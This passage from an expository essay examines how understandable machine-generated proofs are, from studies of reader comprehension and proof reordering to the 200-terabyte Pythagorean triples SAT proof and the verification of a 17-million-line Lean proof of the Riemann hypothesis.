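Alrabbaa and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each step with a score that Horridge's group had developed from its work on minimal axiom sets. The score estimates how hard it is to see that a conclusion follows from given axioms. When the hardest steps in LETHE's and ELK's proofs had different scores, LETHE's was more often the harder one. But because the score rates each step separately, it doesn't measure the effort of learning 362 patterns. Alrabbaa and colleagues concluded that neither size nor this score captures everything that makes a proof difficult.

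The 2022 paper compares elimination proofs with more detailed ones for 327 conclusions from a collection of biomedical ontologies. The detailed proofs were on average 90 per cent larger. Their average step scored 10 per cent lower for complexity, but their hardest step scored 29 per cent higher. Alrabbaa and colleagues took this as a sign that elimination proofs can hide complex inferences. A score based on a step's premises and conclusion may therefore not reflect some of the reasoning between them.

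### Tests with readers

Borgwardt and colleagues asked 16 students with some knowledge of logic to work through proofs of four surprising medical conclusions, including the one about cell cultures. Each student saw one proof as a long text, one as a short text, one as a long formal tree and one as a short formal tree. The axioms always appeared above the proof. The short versions left out trivial statements and merged some simple steps. The students explained each proof aloud on video, and a logic expert rated how well they had understood it.

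The students rated the short proofs as easier, whether they were texts or trees. When they ranked the formats at the end, the short tree had a median rank of 1.5, the short text and the long tree 2, and the long text 3.5. The researchers had expected people with less experience of logic to do better with text, but found no such effect.

These were ratings of difficulty, which can differ from understanding. In their later account of the experiment, Alrabbaa and colleagues say they excluded one person who had rated the proofs as easy without understanding them. They then ran larger online studies that tested comprehension directly. One had 173 participants and used invented words so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. A typical statement was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". Participants had to identify, for example, which statements could correctly replace a step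 in the proof.

The participants ranked trees above texts, but they did not score higher with trees. Being able to open and close parts of the proof did not improve their scores either. But the average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference. In a final study, 108 people worked with simpler proofs in which letters replaced the invented words. They averaged 2.30 out of 6, and again neither format had an advantage.

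None of these studies compared showing a proof with showing only a minimal axiom set. The film example suggests that showing the missing step should help a great deal. Alrabbaa and colleagues also expected this comparison to show a larger effect than comparing trees with texts, but they left it for future work.

### A ship accused of illegal fishing

In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a trace people want to keep. Their material came from Consensus, a reasoning system that can detect suspicious behaviour at sea. In one scenario, Consensus concludes that a ship, the Sea Witch, is fishing illegally. The Sea Witch is not authorised to transfer fish, but it has met another ship, the Fox Carrier, far from shore, apparently to hand over a catch.

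Blom and colleagues wrote three rules for shortening such explanations:

- **Flatten Logic** removes repetition and steps that merely join facts with "and". The full explanation of a blizzard warning, for instance, reports that high winds are forecast and "consequently" that high winds are forecast.
- **Flatten Rules** removes the general rules that connect facts to conclusions. One of these defines illegal fishing to include transferring fish at sea without authorisation.
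- **Filter Knowledge** removes background facts, such as that 35 degrees is hotter than 25 in an explanation of a heatwave.

They recruited 123 people online and kept the answers of 111. Each participant saw six pairs of explanations, drawn from a pool of scenarios about ships and the weather, with a shorter and a longer version side by side, and rated both versions on five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for two of the statements in four of the comparisons.

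| What the shorter version left out | "I understand why": shorter | "I understand why": longer | "It is complete": shorter | "It is complete": longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical repetition | 5.73 | 5.84 | 5.35 | 5.89 |
| Background facts | 6.00 | 6.23 | 5.80 | 6.09 |
| General rules | 5.35 | 5.97 | 5.12 | 5.94 |
| General rules and background facts | 5.34 | 6.44 | 4.90 | 6.39 |

In the last three rows, neither version contained the logical repetition. Readers lost very little without it. They found the full text more complete but not more satisfying or trustworthy, and 65 per cent said it contained no helpful extra information.

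Removing both the rules and the background facts had the largest effect. The shortest account of the Sea Witch goes straight from an aerial patrol seeing turtles on board to the conclusion that the ship is transferring its catch. The longer version adds that the Sea Witch and the Fox Carrier, a refrigerated cargo ship, had been stationary for more than three hours, less than 500 metres apart. It also includes the rule that makes these facts relevant.

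In a separate study, five people with a defence background gave similar ratings. One pointed out that the definition of illegal fishing was essential because, under the system's definition, the offence need not involve any fish. Opinions about background facts varied more. Many readers wanted the explanation of thunderstorm asthma to include the humidity, but they found the temperature comparison in the heatwave explanation too obvious to mention.

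The preference for longer explanations is compatible with the students' preference for short proofs because the researchers had shortened them in different ways. Borgwardt and colleagues merged easy steps but kept every axiom, while Blom and colleagues sometimes removed the rule needed to make sense of the facts. Both results fit the view that readers want only the steps they can't supply themselves. Those steps vary from reader to reader, so no fixed length will suit everyone.

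Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's preferences, not whether the explanations helped them make decisions. An analyst might rate the longer account of the Sea Witch 6 for trustworthiness and still miss a factual error in it.

### Putting the steps in a better order

A program can also make a proof easier to follow just by reordering its steps. Karol Pąk studied this in formal proofs, on the principle that a premise should appear shortly before the step that uses it. The ideal order would let as many steps as possible use the statement immediately before them. Pąk proved that finding this order is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above.

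*Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) instead measures how much a reader has to remember. It compares a proof to a lecture at a chalkboard, where the lecturer writes down each result and erases it after its last use. The measure is based on the number of statements on the board after each step.

For example, suppose that it is wet, that it is cold, and that if it is cold, then if it is wet, the road is icy. We can conclude in two steps that the road is icy. The table shows two possible orders.

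| Step | First order | Statements on the board | Second order | Statements on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is wet | 1 | It is cold | 1 |
| 2 | It is cold | 2 | If cold, then if wet, icy | 2 |
| 3 | If cold, then if wet, icy | 3 | If wet, icy | 1 |
| 4 | If wet, icy | 2 | It is wet | 2 |
| 5 | The road is icy | 1 | The road is icy | 1 |

The peak load is the largest number in the column, 3 for the first order and 2 for the second. The cumulative load is the sum of the column, 9 for the first order and 7 for the second. Lindsay and colleagues use the cumulative load as a stand-in for sustained mental effort. The second order is better because it doesn't mention the wet weather until it is needed.

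They tested the idea on Metamath, a proof assistant that stores steps in the order its checker processes them. This order can be very awkward for people. In Metamath's proof that there is no largest prime number, the first step introduces a statement that the proof doesn't use until step 48.

Trying every order to find the best one would take too long, so the program uses rules of thumb. When a step needs several premises, the program usually presents the one with the heaviest supporting argument first. Otherwise the reader would have to keep the results of the lighter arguments in mind while following the heavy one. In the proof about primes, the new order delays the early statement until step 47, which reduces the peak load from 9 to 6 and the cumulative load from 224 to 137.

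Lindsay and colleagues applied several versions of the method to 47,248 proofs in Metamath's main library. The table shows the average results for a version that uses both measures.

| Type of proof | Number of proofs | Reduction in peak load | Reduction in cumulative load | Proofs with a higher cumulative load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result used more than once | 29,338 | 12.5% | 14.1% | 0.5% |
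| Some results used more than once | 17,910 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 4.3% |

The program can reorder the whole library in less than four seconds, but a new order can improve one measure and worsen another. In one proof about subtraction, the new order lowered the peak load from 5 to 4 and the cumulative load from 24 to 21, but fewer steps used the statement immediately before them. In another proof, the cumulative load fell from 31 to 27 while the peak load rose from 3 to 4. Lindsay and colleagues think a brief rise of this kind may be worth accepting for a lighter load overall.

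The reordered proofs were not tested on human readers, so it is unknown whether a 25 per cent lower load makes a proof noticeably easier to follow. The measure counts a long formula and a short one as equal, although the long one is harder to remember. It also assumes that somebody erases each statement once it is no longer needed. A lecturer can do that for an audience, but a person reading a printed proof doesn't know which statements will come up again.

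## The Pythagorean triples problem: a 200-terabyte proof

A better order helps only if the proof is short enough to read. In 2016 three computer scientists answered a question about whole numbers with a proof that fills almost 200 terabytes. UT Austin's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016) reproduces a news report in which *Nature* compared the proof's size with that of all the digitised text in the US Library of Congress and asked, "but is it really maths?"

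The problem is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Colouring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue avoids all-red triples, because two odd squares add up to an even number, but it makes 6, 8 and 10 all blue.

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that a suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so the answer is no. Graham paid the $100, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

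The two halves of the result need very different amounts of evidence. A computer can find a valid colouring up to 7,824 in about a minute and check it in a second by going through the triples. A proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 has to exclude all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

### How a SAT solver works

A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver is a program that checks whether a set of constraints on true-or-false variables can all be met. Here each number has a variable, which is true if the number is red. Each triple gives two constraints, called clauses, such as "3, 4 or 5 is red" and "3, 4 or 5 is blue". The 9,472 triples up to 7,825 therefore give 18,944 clauses.

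The solver picks a number, guesses its colour and follows the consequences. For instance, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. It continues until every constraint holds or some triple has a single colour. In the second case, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids the combination. If it derives the empty clause, which marks a contradiction as in a resolution proof, no colouring exists.

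Heule and his co-authors first made the problem smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can colour it last, with whichever colour that triple needs, so we can drop the triple. Removing such triples repeatedly left 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples. The two colours are also interchangeable, so they could make one number red from the start. They chose 2,520, which appears in the most triples.

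A program then split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers in each. It looked for numbers whose colours would most restrict the colours of others. It split each case again, producing billions of smaller ones, and a second program refuted them. The researchers first expected this to take 300,000 hours of processor time. They reduced it to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processor cores, by manually adjusting the splitting method.

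| Part of the work | Time or size |
|---|---|
| Splitting into cases | 21,900 processor hours |
| Refuting the cases | 13,200 processor hours |
| Checking the proof log | About 16,000 processor hours |
| Proof log | Almost 200 terabytes |
| Proof log after ordinary compression | 14 terabytes |
| Certificate | 68 gigabytes |

The certificate is much smaller than the log because it lists only the cases, without their refutations. Anyone who wants to check the full log must first regenerate it by running the solver again for about 13,000 hours.

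### A proof log worked by hand

The log lists the clauses the solver added. The line "1 3 0" means "1 or 3 is red". A minus sign before a number means blue, and the zero ends the line. A line starting with "d" deletes a clause. No line includes a reason, so the checker has to find one. It assumes the opposite of the clause, works out which colours that forces, and accepts the line if they lead to a conflict.

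The project's web page, *Introduction for the general public*, illustrates the format with a smaller problem, which is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* of three different numbers has a single colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 8 if 1, 2, 4 and 8 are red and the rest are blue. Up to 9 there are 16 sums, and none of the 512 colourings works. The proof takes three lines if we assume that 1 is blue, which we may do because the colours are interchangeable.

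| Line | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 0 | 3 is red | Suppose 3 is blue. Then 2 is red (1 + 2 = 3), 4 is red (1 + 3 = 4) and 6 is blue (2 + 4 = 6). So 7 is red (1 + 6 = 7) and 9 is red (3 + 6 = 9), but then 2 + 7 = 9 is all red. |
| 5 0 | 5 is red | Suppose 5 is blue. Then 4 is red (1 + 4 = 5), 6 is red (1 + 5 = 6) and 2 is blue (2 + 4 = 6). Since 3 is red, 7 is blue (3 + 4 = 7), but then 2 + 5 = 7 is all blue. |
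| 0 | Contradiction | Since 3 and 5 are red, 2 is blue (2 + 3 = 5) and 8 is blue (3 + 5 = 8). So 9 is red (1 + 8 = 9), 4 is blue (4 + 5 = 9) and 6 is red (2 + 4 = 6), but then 3 + 6 = 9 is all red. |

Anyone who can add could check any of these lines. But the assumption that 1 is blue doesn't follow from the constraints, and the log format, called DRAT, has a more complicated rule for such lines. This rule allows a clause that excludes some solutions, as long as at least one solution would remain if there were any to begin with. Heule and colleagues used it to justify making 2,520 red.

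The log for the Pythagorean triples proof consists of lines like these. Reading it at 25 characters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years, and an average one of the million cases would take about three months. Finding the missing reasons would take additional time.

Programs can check the proof, so people need not trust the solver. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), rebuilt the logs and added detail to make checking simpler, which expanded them from 175 to 389 terabytes. They then ran the logs through a checker that they had proved correct in Coq. The checker confirmed all million cases in 2,608 days of processor time. Their result still depends on the clauses being a correct translation of the problem, but Heule's program for that translation is 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

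In 2017 Heule used a SAT solver on a similar problem about sums and five colours. The proof took up two petabytes, ten times the previous record.

### Does the proof explain anything?

Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a person, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information". Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, classify the Pythagorean triples proof as brute force because the solver's method takes no account of what the formulas mean. The solver's input listed the triples but included no facts about squares, and the number 5,180 served only as a label. A program also divided the problem into cases, whereas people had designed that division in the four-colour proof.

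The computation did produce one fact that a person can appreciate. Once 2,520 is red, every valid colouring up to 7,824 gives the same colours to 2,304 of the numbers. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 can be neither blue nor red. This is a perfectly good explanation of the last step. It leaves the reader wondering why 5,180 and 5,865 must have the same colour, and the only known answer to that is the search.

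Heule and Kullmann defended such proofs in 2017 in *The Science of Brute Force*. They argued that knowledge can matter more than understanding, for example when engineers use the same kind of solver to confirm that a railway system is safe. They also suggested that mathematicians could study huge proofs as objects, perhaps by looking for patterns that deserve a name. A checker can also report which of the original constraints the proof used. When a solver proves that a hardware design has a safety property, this set is often small, which shows that the property doesn't depend on large parts of the design. But they admitted that in colouring problems the set is usually large and gives little insight. Their argument about knowledge is convincing, but what they offered on understanding was mostly a research programme, which they noted hardly anyone had begun.

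### The short proofs of 2026

In 2016 nobody knew whether a shorter proof was possible. Heule and colleagues asked whether the theorem had a proof that people could read, or whether their enormous division into cases was "the best there is". Heule and Kullmann later called short statements that have only very long proofs "alien", and thought the theorem might be one of them. They expected that even if someone found a short proof, it would probably not establish the exact bound of 7,825.

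Two short proofs of the theorem appeared in September 2026. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) presents one that ChatGPT 6.0 Astra found. Leng first asked the model to settle the question for any finite number of colours. When it had not succeeded after ten hours, Leng asked it for a new proof of the two-colour case.

The central idea takes a few lines. Red counts as +1 and blue as −1, and the colours of each triple are multiplied in pairs. If all three colours are the same, the three products add up to 3. Otherwise, two products are −1 and one is +1, so they add up to −1. If no triple were all one colour, the total would be −1 for every triple, and so would any average of these totals. But Leng describes a family of triples for which the average approaches a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so some triple must be all one colour. Showing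 that the average behaves this way takes most of the paper and relies on difficult earlier results, but a reader can see the purpose of that work from the start.

*An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Wesley, 2026) gives another proof, which is seven pages long and needs neither a long computation nor advanced analysis. So the theorem always had a proof that people could follow, but for ten years the only known proof was too long for anyone to read.

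Leng's averages run over larger and larger numbers without limit, so they don't give the bound, the point where the colouring first fails. *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (October 2026) still credited the figure of 7,825 to the 2016 computation. For three colours, even the basic question was open in September 2026, according to Leng. Heule and Kullmann had found a valid three-colouring of the first ten million numbers, so any bound must be larger than that.

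### What proof-length theory can establish

Some short statements have only very long proofs. Dean and Naibo describe a 1974 result by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. For any reasonable set of axioms, some true statements of length *n* have no proof shorter than roughly 2^(2^(*cn*)), where *c* is a constant.

For the true-or-false formulas that SAT solvers handle, the corresponding result depends on NP ≠ coNP, a conjecture most experts believe. If the conjecture is correct, every conventional proof system has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to be practical. More exactly, no fixed power of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

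Neither result applies to the claim about 7,825, because both describe how proof length grows over an infinite collection of statements, and this claim is a single formula. Its shortest proof is at most 200 terabytes, the size of the 2016 log. Proving the conjecture would not show whether the shortest proof is closer to 100 terabytes or 100 pages. In principle, somebody could find out by checking every shorter log, but the number of possible logs doubles with each added bit.

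The DRAT format probably isn't the reason the log is so long. In theory DRAT is as powerful as one of the strongest known proof systems, and Heule and Kullmann expect it to allow proofs about as short as any. But solvers mostly add clauses of the plain kind in the table above, which use little of that power. A much shorter log may exist that no current solver would find.

### Turning a solver's log into steps for a puzzle

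People can follow a solver's reasoning on a small problem if somebody rewrites it. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues do this in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) for problems that have no solution, such as unsolvable timetables and Sudoku puzzles. They want each step to derive a simple fact about one variable, such as "this cell must be a 4", from a few of the user's own constraints and facts from earlier steps.

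A solver's log is unsuitable as it stands. Many of its lines concern several variables at once. Some also mention auxiliary variables, which the software invented when it translated the user's constraints into a form that the solver accepts. The conversion has five stages:

1. Remove every line that draws a conclusion about an auxiliary variable. Any later line that relied on it takes over its reasons.
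2. Replace the solver's constraints with the user's constraints they came from.
3. Delete lines that nothing later depends on.
4. Remove lines about more than one variable, again passing on their reasons.
5. Merge steps that have the same reasons.

The program can also look for a smaller set of reasons for each step, either among the reasons already given or, more slowly, among all the user's constraints and all earlier results.

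In one example, tasks A, B, C and D take 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, and each must start between hour 0 and hour 6. A has to finish before B starts, and C before D. A and C share a machine, as do B and D. The solver's log has 14 lines and two auxiliary variables. The conversion reduces it to five steps, and a search for smaller sets of reasons leaves three:

1. A must start by hour 3, because B has to start by hour 6.
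2. C can't start before hour 3. It would have to finish before A starts, and there isn't time, so it must wait for A.
3. D can't start before hour 7, which is too late.

The explanation no longer mentions the machine that B and D share, since the schedule is impossible without that constraint.

Bleukx and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that builds an explanation from nothing, one step at a time. They used 100 scheduling problems, 100 Sudoku puzzles with a wrong entry, and 102 other models with a deliberate mistake. The table gives the average number of steps, followed in brackets by the average number of user constraints in the hardest step.

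| Method | Scheduling | Sudoku | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion only | 24.3 (2.7) | 85.9 (7.5) | 11.5 (3.5) |
| Conversion, then smaller reasons from all constraints | 2.2 (1.0) | 62.6 (3.4) | 8.6 (2.0) |
| Earlier method | 2.1 (1.0) | 37.2 (1.2) | 7.3 (1.4) |

On the scheduling and Sudoku problems, conversion alone was about 100 times faster than the earlier method, and the slowest version was at least 10 times faster on every set. The earlier method also ran out of time or memory on 29 of the other models, which the table leaves out. But the earlier method's Sudoku explanations were much shorter, because it can choose facts that are easy to explain, while the conversion can use only facts in the log. 63 steps is a lot to read about one wrong entry, and Bleukx and colleagues did not test either kind of explanation on people.

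The same conversion would not make the Pythagorean triples proof readable. To combine the logs of the million cases, Heule and colleagues had to add the choices that defined each case to every clause learned in it. Each case fixes at least 12 numbers, so all these clauses concern more than one variable, and stage 4 would remove them. This would leave little more than one enormous step that derives a contradiction from thousands of triples.

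## The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines of checked proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He published only a four-page note and an archive of code for the proof assistant Lean, whereas Heule and his co-authors had published a paper about their 200-terabyte log.

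The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The function has a standard extension to other values of *s*, including complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and these are called its trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

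### The size of the archive

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the archive, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading it all once would take about 24 years. The average file has about 99 lines, but a reader can't treat the files as independent, because Lean files import results from other files. The longest chain of imports is 203 files long.

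According to Maier, the archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, the notes programmers write to explain what a piece of code is for. Without them, a reader has every step of the justification but no account of the strategy behind it. MYCIN's users also lacked such an account.

At first people thought a prose version would be just as hopeless. Alpöge wrote that he had produced one of more than 250,000 pages, and the number spread worldwide. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’était une blague »*, reports that three days later he apologised and explained that the claim was a joke. He also admitted that his code was full of rubbish.

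### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), responded to an earlier mass release of AI proofs by OpenAI. When Alpöge's archive appeared, volunteers worked through these questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the next day, gave the volunteers' answers.

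| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code proves a different theorem | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | It contains errors | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It changes a definition, so the theorem only looks right | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib |
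| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in Lean's proof checker | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean using the type of natural numbers, but that type includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

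Even compiling a proof this long can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks as they finished. All 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of the release. The exported proof, which spells out the steps for other checkers, is about 62 gigabytes, roughly a three-thousandth the size of the Pythagorean triples log. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in a little over three. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

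No checker rejected anything, but some ran into trouble. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they didn't support one construction in the proof. Another checker reached its default step limit on five files and passed them when Sutherland raised it. Maier notes that on 22 November, after the communities had announced their verdict, Lean's own checker was still working through the complete export, though it had already accepted every file separately.

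### The lines that people had to read

The programs left people with one task, to confirm that the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints everything they had to read. The archive's five theorems take nineteen lines to state, and the list of axioms brings the total to twenty-four. In words, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

Every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½, provided that *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number.

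Artificial Wasteland removes each condition in turn to see what it does. Without the condition about even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The first Lean version of the hypothesis lacked the condition that *s* is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns it one, about −0.977. If this artificial value were 0, the statement without the condition would be false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Since it isn't 0, the condition makes no difference.

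The other theorems needed a fresh reading because their statements were new. One restates the hypothesis, and three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Two of these three cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they allowed a real part of 0, because some L-functions have zeros there.

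Twenty-four lines are enough only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and people have checked that definition. Other famous theorems are harder to state. Buzzard's post mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Another company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups uses about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly missing from Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the proof's success was the best evidence that they were right.

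### Finding the argument in the code

Once people knew what the archive proved, they began to look for the argument, and the treemap was one of the first aids. It draws each file as a rectangle and groups the files by directory. Its counts of files, lines and imports are reliable because they come from a script that reads every file. They also settled a dispute about a report that 204 files were "not referenced anywhere". The import graph shows that every file except the last one, Main.lean, is imported by at least one other file.

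The map is less reliable about what the files mean. A program assigns each file to a branch of mathematics based on the names in the file's code, and its assignments match a language model's reading only about half the time. The more detailed labels for 746 directories, which the treemap describes as "a guide, not a census", come from a language model that was given a digest of the names, not the full proofs.

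To locate particular steps, the map relies on a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who searched the code and read parts of it to match names there to Alpöge's timeline of the discovery. The map marks each match as clear, plausible from its name and position, or weak. Lean would accept the proof even if every lemma's name were misleading.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, gets closer to the mathematics. It divides the argument into 14 components in four layers: the arithmetic supply, the estimate, the analytic engine and the destination. It links its account to 107 statements in the code, out of nearly 1.5 million that the theorems depend on.

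The estimate concerns a weighted count of primes. Let Λ(*n*) be log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*

where the sum runs over the whole numbers *n* up to *y*, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The last two terms subtract the expected size of the sum. For *y* = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 9.114. Subtracting 23.026 and adding 15.772 gives G(10) ≈ 1.861. This is very close to log 2π, which is about 1.838. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference, divided by √*y*, always stays between about −0.046 and 0.046. Here it is 0.007.

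Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G whose height grows like *y* raised to the real part of the zero. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like *y*^0.6 and eventually outgrows √*y*. To rule out such a zero, Alpöge's proof shows that certain combinations of sums like G stay below a bound only slightly higher than √*y*. The proof needs only an upper bound, and only on very long stretches of numbers, each running from some *Y* to *Y*^1.5. If *Y* is 10,000, the stretch ends at a million. The symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

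The hard part is proving the ceiling. Maier explains that the argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem about curves. The method builds a polynomial that vanishes several times at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. Vanishing several times has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude's idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links.

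A reader can therefore learn the plan of the proof in an afternoon. Naskręcki also isolated the steps that derive the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling, and had Lean check them with the ceiling as an assumption. But the atlas mainly points to lines of code for the construction of the ceiling, and only some parts of that construction have separate checks.

Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, later mapped the fields that the proof's steps come from. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he warns that the whole map came from automatic analysis of text and code. The map can show how widely a proof ranges over mathematics, but not which field supplied the important idea.

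### Shorter proofs and longer explanations

The first long exposition, a guide covering only the zeta function, appeared the day after the release. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude and two other AI systems to write it. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes how the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered assumptions. The guide proves none of the thirteen outright. Readers can see from the guide where the difficulty is, but they still depend on Lean for the hardest parts.

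On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and its readable edition about 300,000. At ten seconds a line, the compact edition would take 26 working days to read and the readable one 104. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, which is further evidence that length is a poor measure of clarity. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the compact edition, and all six accepted it.

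McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists other efforts from the same ten days. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps it takes on trust. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. The GitHub user tamnd set out to rewrite the Lean code as ordinary mathematics in a book, *The Riemann Handbook*. These texts are so new that nobody has tested how well readers learn the argument from them. In late November, Buzzard commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

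### Tao on digesting proofs

The mathematician Terence Tao calls this kind of work proof digestion. In a public lecture in the summer of 2026, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for exposition, refereeing, publication and what he called canonicalization. A result is canonicalized when it has "its right proof rather than its first proof", and Tao considered this the most valuable part of the process. He expected proofs to become abundant, but journals and prizes were still based on the assumption that they were scarce.

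Tao applied the idea to the Riemann proof on the day of its release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises how Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day. The result on Euler's equations for fluids had a readable proof, and the one on the Navier–Stokes equations had a readable but incomplete proof. Tao ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested because it existed only in Lean.

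By this standard, the proof is still only partly digested, even with Sernau's version and the early guides. Tao also described AI's record at exposition as "decidedly mixed", because it tends to explain trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly. PROVERB's English proofs had the same fault in a mild form.

### The case against mass-produced proofs

Other critics doubt that machine proofs are worth digesting at all. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton returned to this argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 6 October. The papers claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism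 and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result.

DeMillo and Lipton called the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". Their argument rests on claims about specification, regress, utility and attention. Alpöge's proof is a good test of that argument, though they don't discuss it.

A program can give a valid proof of the wrong theorem if its formal definitions don't match what mathematicians mean. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow cube inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples to work out which solids the theorem covered.

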